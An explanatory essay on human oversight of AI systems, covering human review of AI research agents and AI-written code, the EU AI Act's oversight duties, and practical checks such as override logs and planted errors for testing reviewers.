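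We can't conclude that the AI reviewers were good judges either. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents were quick to give up attractive claims when a test failed. A research lead could therefore receive an honest report, with code that reproduces every number in it, and still draw the wrong conclusion about which methods work.

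Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Both may have made them less generous. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. But they plan to test newer models, and a finding about what agents can't do may soon be out of date.

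How the reviewers found the mistakes is likely to stay relevant for longer. They could judge the papers in detail because they had worked on the same questions. A company that gives a question to agents from the start won't have people with that experience, and its researchers may gradually lose the skill to judge the answers, as AccComp's accountants did. Even if better agents make fewer mistakes, the company might have fewer people who can recognise them.

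### Code review when output doubles

Much of AI research consists of writing code, and human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) show how a mid-sized software firm dealt with the same problem, following 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it into the product, normally after a colleague has reviewed it.

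The firm reached its target. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the firm attributed about 90% of them to AI. Total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
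| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew by a larger factor than their share did, because the total number also grew. There were about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the first column also holds for early 2025, about 11 of the 100 got no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310.

The firm's quality measures barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as drifting down only slightly. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell a little.

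A steady merge rate is almost no evidence about the quality of review, because it would look the same whether colleagues were reading good code carefully or approving everything unread. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the code is merged. If careless reviewers had let through a lot of broken code, developers would probably have reverted more of it, so He and colleagues reasonably conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have prevented many faults.

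But developers revert a change only if someone notices that it is faulty. They have no reason to revert working code that nobody understands, or a feature that reliably does the wrong thing. The share of changes reverted can also fall while the number rises. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 and pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so a developer who used to have 2 reverts in 100 pull requests would now have 2.8 in 180. Her revert rate would fall from 2% to 1.6%. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

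After the goal was announced, AI-written code at this firm was just as likely as other code to get a human review, and it drew about 9% more comments, once He and colleagues controlled for author, month and size. The decline seems to come from the amount of code, which left people reading a smaller share of all of it, whether or not AI wrote it.

Signs of the same problem appear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. In early 2024, about half of the pull requests from people who now run fleets of AI agents got a formal review from someone other than the author. That share later fell below 30%, though the quarterly median was 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. AI-written pull requests in general were also less likely than others to get a human review, typically by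 about eight percentage points. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may be due more to a few very prolific people than to AI-written code itself.

Mistakes are easier to notice in software than in research, because broken code often fails visibly. If an agent wrongly drops a method after a weak test, nothing crashes and there is no change to revert. The company may not learn of the mistake until a competitor gets the method to work, unless it has people retest a sample of the ideas its agents have dropped.

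## The EU requirement of human oversight and the practices that could meet it

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, which means giving a person the job of checking, correcting or stopping the system. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Companies that sell or use hiring and credit software in the EU will therefore have less freedom than an AI company deciding whether to retest the ideas its agents drop.

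### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the Act (European Commission) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

If an employer uses a system to rank job applicants, the recruiter who oversees it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its rankings correctly. She must also be able to decide not to use it for a particular vacancy, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so regulators and courts will have to decide how much a recruiter needs to understand.

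Article 14 mentions automation bias, requiring that overseers be in a position to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning on the screen might satisfy a literal reading, but the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness is weak protection. A court could read the rule more strictly, because a warning that everyone ignores doesn't let anyone oversee the system effectively.

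The Act requires more oversight when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Uber couldn't show that its two reviewers worked independently. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match could do serious harm in these areas.

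Article 14 is mostly about responsiveness, though its rule on interpreting outputs also helps with the test of reasons. It doesn't address who chose the criteria. A recruiter could know that a system ranks people by how long they are likely to stay, and be free to override it, even if nobody at her firm ever chose that criterion.

### Providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer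 has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

This makes sense because the provider knows the software and the deployer knows the workplace, but good oversight needs both kinds of knowledge. A provider can add an override button without knowing that managers will judge staff by how rarely they press it. UnitedHealth's managers reportedly put similar pressure on staff by telling them to stay close to the software's predictions. An employer can give its recruiter plenty of time, but she still can't interpret a score that the provider hasn't explained.

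An employer can also become a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives as examples an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs and one that puts its own brand on another's high-risk system. A personnel department that builds a screening agent on a general chatbot may therefore take on the design duties too, perhaps without realising it.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Act. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a company can avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by showing that its reviewer does meaningful work. The draft guidelines also treat linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so a company can't avoid the Act's high-risk rules by splitting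 a screening tool into parts.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so many systems fall outside the category. A general assistant that a police officer used to look up old football matches would probably not have counted as high-risk, even in the EU.

### Dates, guidance and standards

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

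Companies have more time to prepare but little official advice on how to do it. The draft guidelines deal only with which systems are high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). Guidance on what companies must do had not yet been published when the draft appeared.

Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, which turn the legal requirements into technical specifications. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. DIN, Germany's standards body, published a draft on human oversight on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on situations in which nobody could intervene in time. If these clauses remain in the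 final standard, an on-screen warning alone is unlikely to satisfy it.

The standard may change slowly after that. In October 2025 the European standards bodies decided to speed up their work on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that when the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they can skip the final vote and defer any comments to the next version. If they do this with the oversight draft, a trade union that finds the test for automation bias too weak might have to wait until the second edition for a change.

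It is also unclear how anyone will check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists with empirical tests of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but only a test can show whether people press it when they should. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, company teams tend to assume that pointing to an organisational chart satisfies the duty to assign competent overseers.

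### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) offers a better standard than a chart. It argues that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The Act covers some of these conditions better than others.

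| Condition | What the Act says about it | Someone who might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can override and stop the system, and has authority | An official whose objections others can ignore |
| Access to knowledge | She can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | A recruiter who sees a score but no reasons |
| Self-control | She can remain aware of automation bias, and has support | A reviewer on her 200th case of the day |
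| Fitting intentions | Very little | An employee whose manager rewards agreement with the software |

The gap in the last row is serious. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, Justin Fox had the power to keep a grant and could have read the applications. But he wanted to cancel grants quickly, so neither helped the grant holders. A regulator can't inspect people's intentions, but it can look at their targets, bonuses and deadlines.

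As with meaningful human control, someone could meet all four conditions without having any say in the standard that the system applies.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He concluded that the rules therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, give the public a false sense of security, and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

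Suppose a welfare office buys a tool that wrongly flags 100 out of every 1,000 honest families for fraud. If the tool acted alone, the office would have to defend that error rate, but with a caseworker the office can reply that a person checks every flag. If she clears 20 of the 100 families, the other 80 are no better off than if the tool had acted alone, and they will find it harder to get anyone to discuss the tool.

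Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One could reply to Green that people sometimes oversee algorithms well, as the hotline screeners in Allegheny County did when scores were wrongly low. Green can accept this, because he asks agencies for evidence that their own overseers can do the job, and the Allegheny study is that kind of evidence.

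A stronger reply is that weak oversight is better than none. A family that the tool has wrongly flagged would rather have a caseworker who clears one family in five than no caseworker. The reply holds if the office would have bought the tool anyway. If the office bought it only because the caseworker made it seem safe, the oversight rule has left the 80 families who are not cleared worse off. The argument therefore depends on what organisations would do without that reassurance, which is very hard to find out.

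Green's proposal also suits governments better than companies, since a private employer has no voters to consult, but its demand for evidence could apply to both. The European draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias is a small step towards requiring such evidence, though this kind of test can't show whether an employer should use software to rank people at all.

### Assigning decision rights

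A decision right is the authority to make a particular decision. An organisational chart doesn't usually show who holds such rights over a hiring tool. An employer could write down who sets the tool's criteria, who can change the cutoff, who can reverse a single ranking and who can switch the tool off. One NZ's rule that every AI agent must have a named business owner is a start, but the owner may not have the authority to overrule the agent.

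This takes little more than a few meetings, but people can ignore what they have written down. The law gave Michael McDonald authority over the humanities grants, but DOGE sent the cancellation letters against his advice. His authority would have protected more grants if the letters could only have gone out through his office, after he approved each cancellation.

The evidence for this practice comes from cases like that one, not from trials, so it is hard to say how much it improves decisions. It does at least reveal gaps, since a firm where nobody can say who chose the cutoff learns that it probably came with the software.

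### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can also record their own view before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other designs that make people stop and think, such as a delay before the advice appears, in *To Trust or to Think*. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff who are allowed to choose their interface may pick the one that reduces over-reliance least. People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more from these designs than others did.

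Professionals react in a similar way, but the effect isn't always good. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have become more attached to their own answers after committing to them.

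Deciding first therefore makes most sense when the person is about as good as the system, or has information the system lacks. If the system is much better, people will reject more good advice than bad.

The radiologists who decided first didn't take longer, but they had to look at every X-ray anyway. A recruiter with 300 applications uses a ranking so that she doesn't have to read them all. She could judge just 20 of them, chosen at random, before opening the ranking. At five minutes each, that would take an hour and 40 minutes. Doing so would also give her employer a record of how she judges without the tool, which it would need to notice if her skill was fading.

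### Evidence that is quick to check

Explanations often fail to make people more careful, because reading one can be as much work as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How often people followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money they could earn. Explanations helped when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

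A paragraph of fluent reasons usually doesn't do this. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, the chatbot explained its wrong answers too, and most people who consulted it accepted those answers. A link to a source would often be better. If Copilot's claim about West Ham had come with a link to the club's results for that season, an officer could have found the mistake in under a minute.

Each sentence in an AI-written interview summary could link to the moment in the recording that supports it. These links would expose remarks that the AI had invented or distorted, but somebody would still have to read a few whole transcripts to find important remarks that it had left out.

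A system can also show the probability of each possible answer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a model that assigns a 52% probability to a cell being a plasma cell and 48% to it being another type. Software often reports only the more likely label, even though a patient's cancer diagnosis may depend on the number of plasma cells. If the screen showed both probabilities, the pathologist would know that this cell needs her attention. Gitau also suggests that models could leave the hardest cases unclassified.

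A display of this kind, a traffic light beside ChatGPT's answers, seems to have helped the physicians who saw it. But people may stop checking anything with a green light. As Gitau points out, medical imaging models tend to be overconfident, so some green lights will be wrong.

### Time and the right to refuse

The Act requires that overseers have support, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case. If a proper review takes five minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for it, she can review 72 cases. If the system sends her 720, her employer can hire nine more reviewers, have her review one case in ten, or let her approve all 720 without reading most of them. The last option is the cheapest, and every case still gets a signed approval, as it would with nine more reviewers.

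A right to refuse would make the third option harder. It would let a reviewer leave a case unsigned, without penalty, when she hasn't had time to consider it. Managers could see the unsigned cases pile up, whereas hurried approvals hide the lack of time. If Cigna's doctors had used such a right, the company would have had a very large backlog within days.

Having doctors review claims may make patients wait longer for their money. An insurer could limit the delay by automatically paying claims when the system recommends payment and having its doctors review only those it recommends refusing. Some invalid claims would get through, but wrongly paying for a blood test does less harm than wrongly refusing to pay for one.

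More time alone doesn't make people sceptical of AI recommendations. Money and immediate feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but an employer can give such feedback only if it already knows which recommendations are wrong.

### Override logs

Many organisations could start by recording when staff override a system's advice. Gitau recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters the medical record, that the interface make disagreement easy, and that hospitals look for patterns in the errors. If approving takes one click but overriding requires filling in a form, a low override rate may only mean that staff are avoiding the form.

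The override rate is also a poor measure of how well people are reviewing. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and 50 of them are wrong. The ideal reviewer would override exactly those 50, which is a rate of 5%. Another reviewer could reach the same rate by picking 50 cases at random. Since 5% of all the recommendations are wrong, she would catch

*50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5*

errors on average, and reverse 47 or 48 correct recommendations.

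| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Right decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 950 |
| Overrides 50 cases at random | 5% | 2 or 3 | About 905 |
| Overrides the 50 wrong cases | 5% | 50 | 1,000 |

A regulator who saw only the rates couldn't tell the best reviewer from the worst, and might think the one who approved everything was the problem. If a manager set a target of 5%, staff could meet it without reading anything.

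An override rate of zero over thousands of cases, or a sudden change in the rate, is still worth investigating. Otherwise the log becomes useful only when the organisation finds out which overrides were right. That can take longer than the six months that the Act requires deployers to keep their systems' logs. For example, a borrower may default in the third year, or a new payroll manager may resign after a year.

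### Planted errors

Planting errors avoids this problem, because the organisation knows the right answers in advance. Someone mixes wrong recommendations in with the real ones and counts how many the reviewer stops. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, recommends a "forced error mode" to test how far people trust a high-risk system.

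Suppose an employer plants 40 errors and the reviewer catches eight. Her detection rate is 20%, but with only 40 cases, luck could have moved it a long way in either direction. A standard formula for the range of plausible rates is

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

where *p* is the rate in the test, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* at 0.2 and *n* at 40, it runs from about 10% to 35%. The employer can't tell from this test whether she catches one error in ten or one in three, but it can be fairly confident that she misses most of them.

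The test also distinguishes her from the reviewer who overrides 5% of cases at random, who would have caught about two of the 40. If real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, she will catch about ten of the 50 real errors. But if she makes 50 overrides in total, the other 40 reverse correct recommendations, and the employer ends up with 920 right decisions instead of the 950 it would have had if she had overridden nothing. Here too, the employer would do better to use her doubts to pick cases for a colleague to recheck.

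Planted errors can also help an employer estimate how many real ones there are, which it normally doesn't know. If second looks confirm ten real errors among the cases she doubted, and she catches about 20% of errors, the total is probably around

*10/0.2 = 50*

and about 40 are still in the files. Using the ends of the interval instead of 20% gives a total of anywhere from 29 to 95. That is a wide range, but an employer that believed its tool was nearly perfect would learn something even from the lower figure.

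More planted errors would narrow the range. Measuring a detection rate of about 20% to within five percentage points takes around 250 of them. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need 21 hours to check them. A large employer could spread this work over several months or pool the results of a whole team. It must also ensure that no planted error affects a real person, so invented applicants are safer than false scores for real ones.

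The result will probably overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Adding 40 errors to 1,000 recommendations raises the share that are wrong from 5% to almost 9%, and people are better at finding things that appear more often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, because they are limited to mistakes that someone could think of.

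This extra alertness is an advantage if the employer plants errors all the time. Reviewers would expect mistakes and could learn straight afterwards which ones they had missed. They might resent the tests, especially if a bad score affected their pay. The employer could instead use the results to change working conditions. For example, if the whole team catches fewer errors after three in the afternoon, it probably has too many cases.

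### When the question is wrong

Testing reviewers with planted errors can't show that a standard is bad, because someone has to use a standard to decide what counts as an error. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, for example by turning a patient's need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. If a vendor defines a "high performer" as someone with no gaps in employment, a tester using that definition could plant 40 applicants who have gaps but high scores. A reviewer who caught all 40 would get a perfect result, but the firm would still reject people who had taken a year off to look after a parent.

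Preparing the test can still expose a question that nobody has defined, and a team that can't agree on what would count as a wrong answer isn't ready to ask the software. To plant errors in Fox's spreadsheet, someone would first have had to decide, without a definition, whether restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany relates to DEI.

A bad definition of merit is harder to catch when everyone accepts it. For one vacancy in ten, the hiring manager could write her own criteria before seeing the tool's, and then explain any differences. This would take perhaps half an hour each time and leave a record of what she had considered and rejected. It works less well if she has used the tool for so long that she has adopted its definition of merit.

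The people affected by a decision may notice what the professional using the system misses. Ji complains that research on oversight usually concentrates on that professional and neglects the people affected. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but this notice wouldn't tell an applicant that her year at home had counted against her. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of some decisions, if they ask for one. If enough applicants asked, and someone at the firm read their replies, the firm might learn that it had been looking for the wrong people.
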